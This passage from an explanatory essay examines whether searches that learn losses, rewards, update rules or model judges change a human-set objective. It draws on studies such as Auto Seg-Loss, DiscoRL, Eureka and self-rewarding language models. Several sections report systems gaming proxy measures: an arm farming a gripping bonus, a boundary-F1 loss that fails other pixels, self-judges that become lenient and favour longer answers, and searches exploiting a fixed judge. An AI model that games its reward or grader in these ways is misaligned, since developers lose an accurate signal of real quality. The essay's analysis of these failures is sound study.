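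*Auto Seg-Loss* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2020) narrows the search by taking the formula of each segmentation metric, replacing its yes-or-no steps with smooth curves, and adjusting only the shape of the curves. Two of its metrics correspond to those in the factory example. Global accuracy is the share of all pixels that the model gets right, and mean accuracy calculates that share for each category and averages the results, as balanced accuracy does. Boundary F1 scores only the edges of regions. The table gives the results on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs.

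| Training loss | Global accuracy | Mean accuracy | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.17 | 87.31 | 65.30 |
| Searched for global accuracy | 95.47 | 88.95 | 64.41 |
| Searched for mean accuracy | 91.28 | 92.66 | 35.62 |
| Searched for boundary F1 | 2.66 | 6.51 | 74.83 |

Training with the loss searched for mean accuracy lowers global accuracy by four points, the same trade-off as in the factory. A handwritten cross-entropy with extra weight on some categories had almost the same mean accuracy, 92.61. The last row is a more extreme case. Its loss, searched for boundary F1, produces the best edges in the table but gets nearly every other pixel wrong, because boundary F1 ignores those pixels. Li, Tao and colleagues noticed this because they had also computed the other metrics. Training on two searched losses at once restored most of the overall quality.

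### Learning a loss by gradient

Evolution has to train a network for nearly every formula that it scores. Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, found a more direct route by making the loss a small neural network, with φ as its weights. This network takes the right answer and the model's prediction and returns a number, which the model then tries to reduce. The software alternates between two steps:

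$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_{\varphi}(\theta), \qquad \varphi_{\text{new}} = \varphi - \eta \nabla_{\varphi} T\big(\theta_{\text{new}}(\varphi)\big)$$

In the first step, the model learns a little from the current learned loss. In the second, the software measures the updated model with T, a task loss that people chose, such as squared error. Since the updated model depends on φ, the chain rule gives the direction to change φ in so that the next learning step goes better. The step sizes α and η are fixed in advance.

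Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its prediction. It starts at 0, and the right answer is 1. The learned loss is φ(1 − θ)², with φ starting at 1, and the step size α is 0.1. The first step moves θ to 0.2φ, which is 0.2. The task loss is then (1 − 0.2φ)², or 0.64, and its slope with respect to φ is −0.32, so raising φ reduces the task loss. If the step size for φ, η, is 1, φ becomes 1.32, and the next attempt from θ = 0 reaches 0.264. With further updates, φ approaches 5, at which point a single step reaches the right answer. Changing φ makes the steps longer but leaves the target at 1.

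Bechtle and colleagues trained their loss function on one randomly drawn task, then used it on ten new tasks of fitting sine curves and four of telling handwritten digits apart. The models learned better with it than with the task loss. The researchers also applied the method to simulated robots and other agents.

A loss learned from only the first step or two of training may work well early and badly later. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Online Loss Function Learning*, therefore updated the loss after every training step, using cross-entropy or squared error as the fixed outer measure. They compared three ways of training on seven datasets, with ten runs of each. For one network on CIFAR-10, the test error was 10.30% with cross-entropy, 10.15% with a loss learned by Bechtle and colleagues' method and then frozen, and 8.35% with the changing loss. On CIFAR-100, the figures were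 30.46%, 31.08% and 26.68%. The frozen method still had higher error when it looked up to 20 steps ahead.

The changing losses tended to punish bad mistakes heavily at first and more mildly later, and often flattened out towards the end, which effectively stops training. They also acted as a learning-rate schedule. This gave them a slight advantage in the comparison, because these runs had no separate schedule and engineers normally lower the learning rate as training goes on. Cross-entropy with a well-tuned schedule might make up some of the difference.

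More recent work tends to treat the loss as one of several parts to be learned. Raymond's 2025 thesis includes a method that learns a model's starting weights, its optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and its loss together. It also describes how patterns in learned losses led to a new handwritten loss that is quicker to compute. In *EvoRank* (2026), which cites both AutoLoss-Zero and Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, a language model guides the evolution of ranking systems. *EvoRank* advises teams to measure the noise in their evaluation before starting, to check with one hand-built candidate that improvements larger than the noise are possible, and to judge results by a held-out audit instead of the loop's own scores. This advice suits loss search well because the gains can be small. On one task, AutoLoss-Zero scored 34.8, against 34.7 for the best handwritten combination.

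### Whether the searcher has changed the objective

Under Premise 2 of the fixed-objective argument, the searcher cannot change the metric. In all of these methods, the searcher changes the loss that each model trains on but not the metric used to choose among losses. The premise therefore holds, and the argument stands, if "objective" means the metric. If it means the loss, the premise is false, most clearly for the method of Raymond and colleagues, which changes the loss thousands of times in one training run.

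A statute that exempted systems "with a fixed objective" could easily be read in the second sense, as requiring a fixed loss function, since Raymond, for one, calls the loss function "the primary learning objective". That reading would exclude much routine work. Many engineers add a penalty on large weights to the loss and let a searcher set the penalty's strength, which changes the loss just as the factory's searcher did. The exemption would then cover only the ordinary hyperparameter searches that leave the loss unchanged, which needed no clarification. It makes more sense to define the objective as the measure used for selection.

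That measure is harder to identify in some methods than in others. In genetic programming it is a validation score, and an inspector can ask for the code. Gradient-based search needs an outer measure that changes smoothly, which rules out accuracy and balanced accuracy. Raymond and colleagues use cross-entropy to improve the loss and report error rates at the end. People chose both measures, but the search optimizes only cross-entropy. If a factory learned its loss this way and said its metric was balanced accuracy, it would be describing the test it applied afterwards, not the objective of the search.

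The models scored during the search may differ from the ones people will use. To save time, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen trained for 2,000 steps during the search and for 20,000 afterwards. For segmentation, AutoLoss-Zero used a smaller network, images a quarter as wide and a tenth of the usual training. A fixed metric can favour losses that do well under these conditions but poorly at full length, a bias that Raymond and colleagues set out to remove. Their method uses validation images to adjust the loss at every step. The model never trains on those images directly, but they still affect its weights, so a good score on them afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks. Both problems arise without anyone altering the metric. The first calls for a full-length test of the winning loss, and the second for separate test data.

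### Taking a learned loss to another task

Raymond counts easy transfer to new models and tasks as an advantage of learned losses. This complicates a fixed-objective exemption, because a loss found under one metric still favors what that metric rewards when someone uses it under another.

Suppose the factory's packing department wants a model that spots scuffed boxes, and borrows the crack detector's loss with its weight of 20. Letting a scuffed box through costs about as much as throwing a good one away, so the department sensibly chooses plain accuracy as its metric. Its searcher tries hundreds of network layouts and trains them all with the borrowed loss. Each model will lean towards flagging any group of boxes in which more than one in 21 is scuffed, although plain accuracy calls for flagging a group only when more than half are. The department's metric meets every condition of the fixed-objective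 argument, but it can only rank the layouts against each other and can't correct a bias they all share.

Li, Tao and colleagues measured this effect on real data by training networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, with losses they had found on PASCAL VOC. Compared with cross-entropy, the loss found by optimising for mean accuracy raised mean accuracy from 87.01 to 88.66 but lowered global accuracy from 96.44 to 94.68. The loss found by optimising for boundary F1 raised that score from 62.24 to 77.99, but global accuracy fell to 4.09. Li, Tao and colleagues present this as evidence that their losses generalise, which is fair if the new user wants to improve the same metric as the original user, but a user with a different metric would get a loss that makes the wrong trade-off between metrics.

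The packing department could easily protect itself by including ordinary cross-entropy among its candidates, since a comparison on plain accuracy would then show that the borrowed loss does worse. A defender of the exemption could add that the preference still came from people, the engineers who chose balanced accuracy for crack detection. Premise 3 is about machines redefining improvement, and no machine did so here.

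This reply works for a preference that somebody chose, but a learned loss can also carry preferences that nobody chose, such as Baikal's penalty for near-certain predictions. If the packing department sent every box that its model was less than 80% sure about to a person, a model trained with Baikal might send nearly all of them, and neither department's metric would have revealed the problem beforehand. A loss can also carry information that its new users cannot see. In one experiment, Bechtle and colleagues let the outer measure use the true frequency of a sine wave while they trained the loss. The finished loss then guided new models to the right frequency without access to it, where ordinary squared error got stuck. The information helped in that case, but it was stored in the weights of a neural network, and Raymond describes such losses as black boxes.

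A loss may also be learned from problems even further removed from the task it is used for. *Generating meta-learning tasks to evolve parametric loss for classification learning* (2021) reports a neural-network loss trained on randomly generated problems simple enough that the correct model was known in advance. The outer objective was based partly on how far each trained model was from the correct one. The loss then outperformed both cross-entropy and squared error on much harder, real classification tasks. People set the standard by writing the problem generator, but only through problems that had no practical use in themselves.

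Reusing a learned loss weakens the argument most when the loss moves from the inner level to the outer one. This can happen without a deliberate decision. Engineers often compute the training loss on validation images as well, and use its lowest value to decide when to stop training or which of two versions of a model to keep. If the loss is learned, they are then selecting models with a function that a search produced. Suppose two crack detectors label every validation image correctly, one with 99% confidence each time and the other with 71%. They tie on accuracy and balanced accuracy, but the less confident one has the lower validation loss under Baikal (1.49 versus 2.81). An inspector who checked the scoring code for balanced accuracy would find it exactly as the engineers wrote it, even though the team had stopped using that metric to choose models.

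## Meta-learned objectives in reinforcement learning

Unlike a crack detector, which trains on photographs labelled with the right answers, a robot arm that packs parts into boxes has no list of right movements and gets only an occasional signal of success, such as a part landing in the box. In reinforcement learning, engineers must decide how that signal should change the arm's behaviour, but they can leave much of the decision to a search. The search produces a meta-learned objective, which is an inner objective learned across many training runs so that agents trained on it score well on an outer objective.

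### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment such as a video game or a simulated factory. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment gives back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the function, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and most methods discount later rewards:

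$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.90 to the return when it arrives after 10 steps and 0.37 when it arrives after 100. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

This is difficult when rewards are rare. If the arm earns one point for each packed part, an untrained arm may move around all day without earning any. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards, such as 0.1 points each time the gripper closes on a part. But an arm can then earn 4 points by picking up and dropping the same part 40 times, more than the 3.3 points it would earn by packing three parts. Because of problems like this, designing rewards by hand usually takes several attempts.

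A search can choose the hints instead, and people can judge them by the original reward:

$$\eta^{*} = \arg\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[G(\theta_N)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + U_{\eta}(\theta_i,\ \text{experience}_i)$$

Here θ is the policy's weights, η describes the learned objective, and U is the change this objective makes to the weights after each batch of experience. The agent's "lifetime" is N such changes. The average is over environments and starting weights. The formula has the same two levels as the one for automated machine learning, with return in place of the validation metric. Such a search would discard the gripping bonus, because arms trained on it pack few parts.

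### Learned rewards

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, had a second neural network compute a bonus for each state and action. They call this bonus the intrinsic reward, and the reward that defines the task the extrinsic reward. Their software alternates between two updates:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_{\theta} J^{\text{ex+in}}(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta \nabla_{\eta} J^{\text{ex}}(\theta')$$

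J is the expected return, and α and β are step sizes. The first update trains the policy on a weighted sum of the two rewards. The second adjusts the bonus so that policies trained on it earn more extrinsic reward, using the chain rule as Bechtle and colleagues did with a learned loss. The inner objective is the combined reward, and the outer objective is the extrinsic reward alone.

In the experiments on Atari games, the extrinsic reward was the change in the game's score, so the games' designers set the outer objective. The software limited each change to between −1 and 1, so small and large prizes counted the same in the search, although the published results use full scores. Agents with a learned bonus beat the same agents without one on all 15 games, by more than ten percent on nine of them. The comparison somewhat favours the bonus, because the researchers tried several settings for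 it on each game and reported the best, while the agents without it kept their default settings.

They also tested simulated robots that received their reward only every 20 steps. The learned bonus helped on four of the five robots and hurt on the other. They then trained the policy on the bonus alone, so the task's reward affected the policy only through the network that had learned the bonus. The results were about as good as with the combined reward on three robots, better on one and worse on one.

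Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, learned reward functions over many agent lifetimes and found that these also worked for other kinds of agents and in environments with changed dynamics. They explain that a policy captures how to behave, while a reward captures what to strive for. This makes a learned reward easier to transfer, and it also makes it more important who decided what it rewards.

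*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind agents whose rewards evolved during training. The researchers trained 30 agents together on a version of the video game Quake III in which two teams try to capture each other's flags. A win or loss arrives once, after thousands of actions, and agents trained on that signal alone learned nothing. The game also gives points for events such as capturing a flag, so each agent had its own learned rule for converting these points into internal rewards. The inner objective was the sum of the internal rewards, and the outer objective was the probability that the agent's team won. The software periodically replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones, making small random changes to the copies' internal rewards and other settings.

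A pair of these agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players on maps that neither side had seen. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against a fixed pair of agents but won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The agents reacted to nearby opponents in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, so some of their advantage was speed. The agents still won more often than humans after the researchers reduced their aim to a human level.

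The game's rules define a win, but the search measured wins against other members of the population, which kept improving. As with self-play generally, a win late in training therefore took more skill than a win early on. The researchers could check real progress only in separate tournaments that included scripted opponents and people.

### Learned update rules

An agent with a learned reward still learns through an algorithm that people wrote. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the loss in such an algorithm with a neural network that takes the agent's recent experience as input. The inner objective is to minimise this loss. The outer objective is the return the agent earns at the end of its training, in environments whose rewards people wrote.

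The search makes 64 randomly altered copies of the loss and uses each to train four agents from scratch. It then moves the loss towards the copies whose agents earned the highest returns, and repeats the process 5,000 times. A standard loss guides the agents at first, and its influence falls to zero over the first 500 rounds.

On several simulated robots, agents trained with the finished loss learned faster and reached higher rewards than agents trained with PPO, a widely used handwritten algorithm. In most of these tests, only the PPO agents had access to the reward, so the learned loss had to infer the right behavior from the robot's states and actions. Its weight updates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with PPO's, so it was not simply a copy of PPO.

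The loss also transferred to a modestly different task. During meta-training, a four-legged robot had to reach only targets to its right. With the finished loss, new robots learned to reach targets on the left, whereas robots controlled by a directly learned policy kept walking the wrong way. At first, the loss transferred poorly to longer training. A one-legged hopper's performance improved for the 128 updates allowed during the search, then declined and eventually collapsed when training continued. Houthooft and colleagues fixed this by starting each agent in the search from a randomly chosen policy trained in earlier rounds.

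Most reinforcement learning algorithms have the agent predict the return it can expect from each state, called the state's value, and use these predictions to judge actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) instead uses a search to determine what the agent should predict. The agent produces 30 numbers with no preset meaning. A learned update rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), sets a target for these numbers and determines how to change the probability of each action taken. Its inputs are the reward, the discount, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's predictions. Because it doesn't take the state or the list of possible actions as input, people can use it in very different environments.

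The outer objective combines expected return with extra terms, added because training was otherwise unstable. The researchers defined return through the rewards in 15 toy environments, most of them small grids in which the agent collects objects. The extra terms reward update rules that keep the agent's choices and predictions from becoming too certain, and penalise large updates. People chose these terms and their weights too, but describing the outer objective as return alone would leave them out.

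The search came close to rediscovering values, since the researchers could train a small network to estimate true values from the 30 numbers, even for shorter horizons than the one the rule used. LPG beat A2C, a standard handwritten algorithm, on most of the toy environments. Although the search included no Atari games, LPG trained agents to superhuman scores on 14 of them, but it did worse than A2C overall. Adding toy environments with delayed rewards to the search greatly improved the Atari results. The choice of environments therefore shapes a learned rule just as the choice of metric does, and Oh, Hessel and colleagues warn that a rule may pick up unintended biases from them.

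People can also study a learned rule and use it to write their own. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers ran a search that learned one component of the objective, analysed the result, and used what they found to write a new algorithm as an explicit formula. That algorithm matched or beat the best existing methods on simulated robots. The restriction on "found systems" proposed by a co-author of *A Narrow Path* would ban the learned version but not the written one, although the written one came from studying the learned one.

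### The rule published in *Nature*

The largest experiment of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for the *Nature* paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, describes an update rule named DiscoRL. The agent makes some predictions with a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action, and others with no fixed meaning. A neural network called the meta-network takes these predictions and the agent's rewards as input and defines the loss that trains both the policy and the predictions.

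Meta-training starts with a random meta-network, which gives a useless learning rule. The software runs a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all learning by the same rule. It estimates how well the agents perform and traces this estimate back through their updates to the meta-network. The resulting meta-gradient shows how to change the rule so that the agents would have performed better. After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

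The inner objective is the meta-network's loss, and the outer objective is the reward agents earn in their environments. People supplied the outer objective, since designers and benchmark builders had written the rewards and the DeepMind team chose the environments. The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. The second, Disco103, also learned from ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

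The scale is far larger than in the toy environments. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), agents in the *Nature* experiment lived for 20 million to 200 million steps, and Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps in total. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips.

The researchers tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, neither of which was used in its training. They also tested both versions on three environments that neither version was trained on, which were the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. According to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, DiscoRL beats or competes with the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks. It also worked in environments with very different observations and actions, and for agents with more weights and more data than those in the search. Performance rose with the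 number and variety of training environments. Some of the unlabelled predictions signalled upcoming large rewards, and others signalled how uncertain the policy's choice of action would soon be.

Gaspard tested the frozen Disco103 rule at a much smaller scale, alongside the well-known handwritten algorithm DQN and a new rule, GREMLIN, trained with DiscoRL's procedure. The table gives the average score of five agents after four million steps. The untrained column shows agents that learned from GREMLIN in its random starting state.

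| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert, trailed it on four tasks, and led on Seaquest by a margin that is small compared with the differences between individual agents. On Breakout it did barely better than an untrained rule. These results don't refute the *Nature* paper, because Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the game console's memory instead of the screen, and their lifetimes were a fifth of the shortest in DiscoRL's meta-training. The results do show that a rule may perform well under the conditions in which it was discovered and poorly under smaller-scale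 ones, so a good record elsewhere is no substitute for measuring return in a new setting.

GREMLIN also bears on who set the outer objective, because random neural networks generated its training games. One network determined how the game responded to each action. The reward combined a penalty for departing from a randomly drawn strategy with a score from another random network. Gaspard then kept 16 games in which a version of DQN could learn to beat simple patterns of action. The resulting rule did better than it had before training on all 26 test games, including the six in the table, but DQN still beat it on all six.

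Gaspard wrote the procedure that generated these rewards, but nobody chose what any particular game rewarded. Premise 1 of the fixed-objective argument, that people choose the metric before the search begins, is true of the procedure but hardly true of the rewards it generated. This seems harmless, since the random goals disappeared with the games and the rule learned only how to learn. Even so, the accurate statement that "the agents maximised return" doesn't by itself show that the return expressed something a person wanted.

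### Reward functions written by language models

*Eureka* (2023) describes a system that uses the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions as code. The system trains simulated robots with each function and returns the results to GPT-4, which uses them to write better versions. The inner objective is the reward function GPT-4 wrote, and the outer objective is a human-written measure of success at the task.

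The model's rewards matched or beat rewards written by human experts on every task in one set, and on 15 of 20 tasks in a harder set that tested dexterous movement. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the system still reached human level on most tasks in the first set. Most of the successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and some followed principles that may be counterintuitive. People are therefore unlikely to arrive at the same inner objective by writing their own rewards, even if they use the same measure of success.

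Code has an advantage over a neural network here because an engineer can read it. An engineer who found a large bonus for closing the gripper would see what might go wrong. But the same language model could also write the measure of success. If nobody reviewed that measure, premise 1 would be as doubtful as it is for an AI assistant that writes its own scoring function.

Language models can also propose whole learning algorithms. Code has no gradient, and a small change in an update rule may alter learning completely, so the search usually has to train agents with each candidate and compare their scores. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with alternatives such as evolving a neural network, because researchers had rarely tested the methods against each other. A 2026 experiment goes further than *Eureka*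 by evolving the reward designers themselves while their tasks change.

### When people still measure return

While a search is running, these methods mostly support the fixed-objective argument. The search can change the bonus, the loss or the entire update rule, but it chooses between candidates by their return, which comes from rewards it cannot edit. As with learned losses for classifiers, premise 2 therefore holds only if "metric" means the measure used for selection, here return. The learned part can be larger than it is for classifiers, and may include what the agent predicts and how it judges its own actions.

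A finished rule used in a new environment is a harder case. The weights of Disco103 are public, so the factory could download the rule and use it to train its packing arm. The engineers would write a reward, perhaps one point for each packed part and minus five for each broken one. But the targets used to update the weights of the arm's controller at each step would come from a neural network that learned to produce them by training on video games. No person wrote the criterion behind those targets, and it would be hard for anyone to state.

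A defender of the exemption would reply that people still measure return in the factory. If trained arms pack too few parts or break too many, the engineers will see this in the score and go back to a handwritten algorithm. The learned rule would then only produce candidates, like a new kind of optimiser.

This reply is convincing when the engineers have a reward they trust, test finished arms against it before using them, and train another arm with a standard algorithm for comparison. DiscoRL strengthens the reply because its rule takes the reward as an input. If the factory raises the penalty for broken parts, the rule receives different rewards, and training can then make the arm gentler.

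The reply is weaker when the learned rule does not take the reward as input. Suppose the factory had evolved a loss like Houthooft and colleagues', which takes only the arm's positions and movements as input, in a simulation that rewarded speed. If the parts later become more fragile, the loss will keep training arms to be fast, even if the engineers change the reward. Houthooft and colleagues had to give their loss the reward as well in one task, because the right direction for a hopping robot was sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards, and the robot's movements did not indicate which.

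Engineers could still measure the new return and reject the fast arms. But Houthooft and colleagues suggest using their method for systems that train in simulation and then work in the real world, where rewards are hard to measure. The defender's reply may fail completely there, because if nobody measures return in the new setting, the learned loss is the only criterion and the human-set metric applied only in the simulation. A reward that is too hard to measure at every step may still be practical to check once a day, by counting the packed and broken parts in a sample of boxes. Engineers could use the daily count to decide which arms to keep, though an arm could change a good deal between counts.

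The timing of the check also matters. The one-legged hopper would have passed a test after 128 updates and failed one much later, with the same loss and reward throughout. An agent that keeps learning in use needs repeated measurement for as long as it learns.

Return can also rise while the agent gets worse. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103, a rule discovered in environments with a single learner, to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In one short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07, but with the partner's original, untrained version, the trained agent's return was 0.12 lower than before training. The partner had learned to make up for the agent, which the team's return did not show. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a handwritten algorithm for teams, in both team return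 and improvement with unfamiliar partners.

The learned rule does not seem to cause the misleading score, since the score also misleads for MAPPO, which people designed. In a task where agents fly in formation, team return overstated the improvement with unfamiliar partners by 0.65 for Disco103 and by 1.21 for MAPPO. In a cooking game, MAPPO scored 18.49 with the partner it had trained with and 2.99 with others, while Disco103 scored 9.96 with others. An engineer who wants an arm that can work beside any other arm would need to measure that ability directly, whether the learning rule was learned or written by a person.

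## Language models as judges of improvement

Engineers cannot count how helpful an answer is or how good a research paper is, the way they can count the parts a robot arm packs. Asking people to grade thousands of outputs is slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge, a trained model whose verdicts serve as the score. Weston and Foerster call this a standard building block for the most advanced models. Chen and colleagues classed 318 of the 1,250 papers in their survey as work on evaluators, and 82% of those date from 2026. The count of 318 somewhat overstates the topic's weight in the field, because they ran an extra search for papers on judges. They argue that every self-improving loop relies on some signal that stands in for human judgement, and that the quality of this signal limits how far the loop can go.

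### How a model comes to supply the score

A reward model learns from human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and engineers train the model to give each answer a number r that predicts these choices:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If answer a scores one point more than answer b, the formula predicts that people will prefer a 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Engineers then freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the reward in this method already comes from a model, although one that has learned from people.

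Engineers can also skip the comparisons and give an ordinary language model a rubric, a written list of what earns points. Yuan and colleagues' rubric gives an answer one point for being relevant, another for covering much of the question, and so on up to five. They tested a model on pairs of answers that people had already ranked, and with this rubric its scores matched the human order for 65.1% of the pairs. When the same model used another five-point rubric, which described levels of quality to choose from, the figure was only 26.6%. An inspector who read either prompt would learn little about how well the judge followed human preferences.

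The two methods can also be combined. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, engineers train a reward model on a language model's feedback, then keep the reward model fixed while using it to train the final system. A judge can also pick the best of several answers to a prompt, which requires no training. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the practice, describes both uses. Picking the best answer is the same procedure as random search in automated machine learning, with the judge's score as the metric.

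Some systems use language models to review research papers. Chen and colleagues describe the AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, for about $15 a paper. They also report a test that ran several coding agents through the whole research process. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also examined the code and data, and a separate human review, showed that this result was too optimistic. In another benchmark, twelve leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and tended to be too generous. A search for better AI methods that used such a reviewer as its metric would reward papers that read well, even if their experiments didn't support them.

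### Models that grade their own work

Yuan and colleagues had a single model both write answers and grade them. They started with Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They generated the grading examples with a model and kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to a new prompt and graded each three times. The software averaged the grades and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. It then trained the model to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The updated model wrote and graded the answers in the next round. Iteration 1 was the first model, trained only on the starting data.

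| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked in the same order as people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The judge improved slightly without any new human grades, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the model getting better at following instructions in general. This is some evidence against a strict reading of Chen and colleagues' claim, since the limit that the judge set moved during training. But most of the judge's skill came from the human-based examples, which had raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-grading. The answers also more than doubled in length, and longer answers tend to get higher grades, so it is hard to say how much of the gain in wins came from better answers. Yuan and colleagues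 acknowledge this, and call the results preliminary because they ran only three iterations.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and two American universities, gave the same model a third role as meta-judge. In this role, the model compared two of its own gradings of an answer and picked the more accurate one, and the software trained it on these choices too. To stop answers from getting longer, the software preferred the shortest of the answers with nearly the top score. Over four rounds, a small Llama 3 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, again judged by GPT-4, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers hardly grew. An outside judge is not always better, since replacing the self-judge with a strong external reward model lowered the first-round win rate from 27.9% to 24.6%.

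The judge became more lenient. When two gradings had different scores, the meta-judge picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The meta-judge also became more likely to choose whichever grading came first. When the scores were the same, it chose the first grading 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

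This drift is easy to miss from inside the loop because a rising average score looks like progress. Later studies found related problems. Chen and colleagues cite work on self-trained verifiers in which scores kept rising while accuracy stayed flat. They also cite Tan and colleagues, who found that rewards tied to a model's own confidence give too much credit to its most confident mistakes, so training reinforces them. In another study, image models trained to agree with their own answers became more consistent but made less use of the image. A crack detector trained that way could become very consistent while making little use of its images of the parts.

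Self-grading can work well when an answer is easier to check than to find. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) trained models on their own verdicts for number puzzles and for integration problems from a student competition at MIT. A proposed integral can be checked by differentiating it, which is much easier than integrating. The self-judging models stayed in line with formal checks. When the model also wrote its own practice problems, a small model improved by 8% over its starting point and beat GPT-4o on integration. Even a reliable outside check does not guarantee stability. Chen and colleagues report a study of code generation that used such a check for the reward, in which the share of programs that passed their tests rose and then collapsed within a single training run.

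### What judges get wrong

A judge's errors matter most when they favour one kind of candidate. Many judges prefer longer answers, for example, and some change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. Many also favour their own answers, but that is harder to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a model that ranks its own text first may be right.

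*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes separating the two explanations by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgements of the same answers, and treating only the difference as bias. *UDA* (2025) compares models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings. On one benchmark, this measure of bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models undervalued their own work. Larger models tended to favour their own answers when the answers were anonymous, but did so less when they could see which model wrote each answer. Showing the names had the opposite effect on smaller models. Developers therefore have to measure self-preference for each judge, rather than correct for it with one standard adjustment.

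Researchers sometimes prompt the judge to ignore these features. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt instructing the model not to let order, length or the assistants' names influence its verdict. The Meta-Rewarding researchers went further by running every comparison in both orders and reweighting the results, but they still reported that the remaining position bias held back the third round.

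### The factory search with a model judge

Suppose the factory returns to its original four candidates, from which it picked the model with a weight of 100 using balanced accuracy on human labels. This time it uses a model judge to label each of the 10,000 validation images as cracked or sound. The judge never labels a sound part as cracked, but it labels parts with the faintest cracks as sound. Suppose also that each candidate catches the most visible cracks and misses the faintest. The table shows each candidate's balanced accuracy under three sets of labels.

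| Weight on cracked images | Cracks really missed (of 100) | Human labels | Judge passes 20 cracked parts | Judge passes 40 cracked parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 79.5% | 87.0% | **99.5%** |
| 30 | 20 | 89.0% | **99.0%** | 98.9% |
| 100 | 5 | **92.5%** | 94.9% | 94.8% |

When the judge passes 20 cracked parts, the search keeps the model that misses 20 cracks, and when the judge passes 40, it keeps the model that misses 40. The winner misses the same cracks as the judge because the judge counts every faint crack that a better model finds as a false alarm. The judge that passes 40 cracked parts still agrees with the human labels on 99.6% of the images, and the winner's score is higher than any candidate got with human labels, so the engineers would have good reason to think the search had worked.

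The result depends on the judge and the candidates missing the same cracks. If the judge instead passed 40 randomly chosen cracked parts, the three useful candidates would score about 79%, 89% and 92%, almost the same as with human labels, and the search would still choose the model with a weight of 100. The judge's overall error rate would be the same in both cases. Shared errors are most likely when the judge and the candidates come from the same model, as in self-rewarding training, but they can also arise when both have learned from similar photographs.

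### Optimising hard against a fixed judge

In the factory, the judge labels the same 10,000 images for every candidate. A judge that grades free text keeps facing new answers, and a strong search will find some that the judge scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the judge's score then diverges from true quality.

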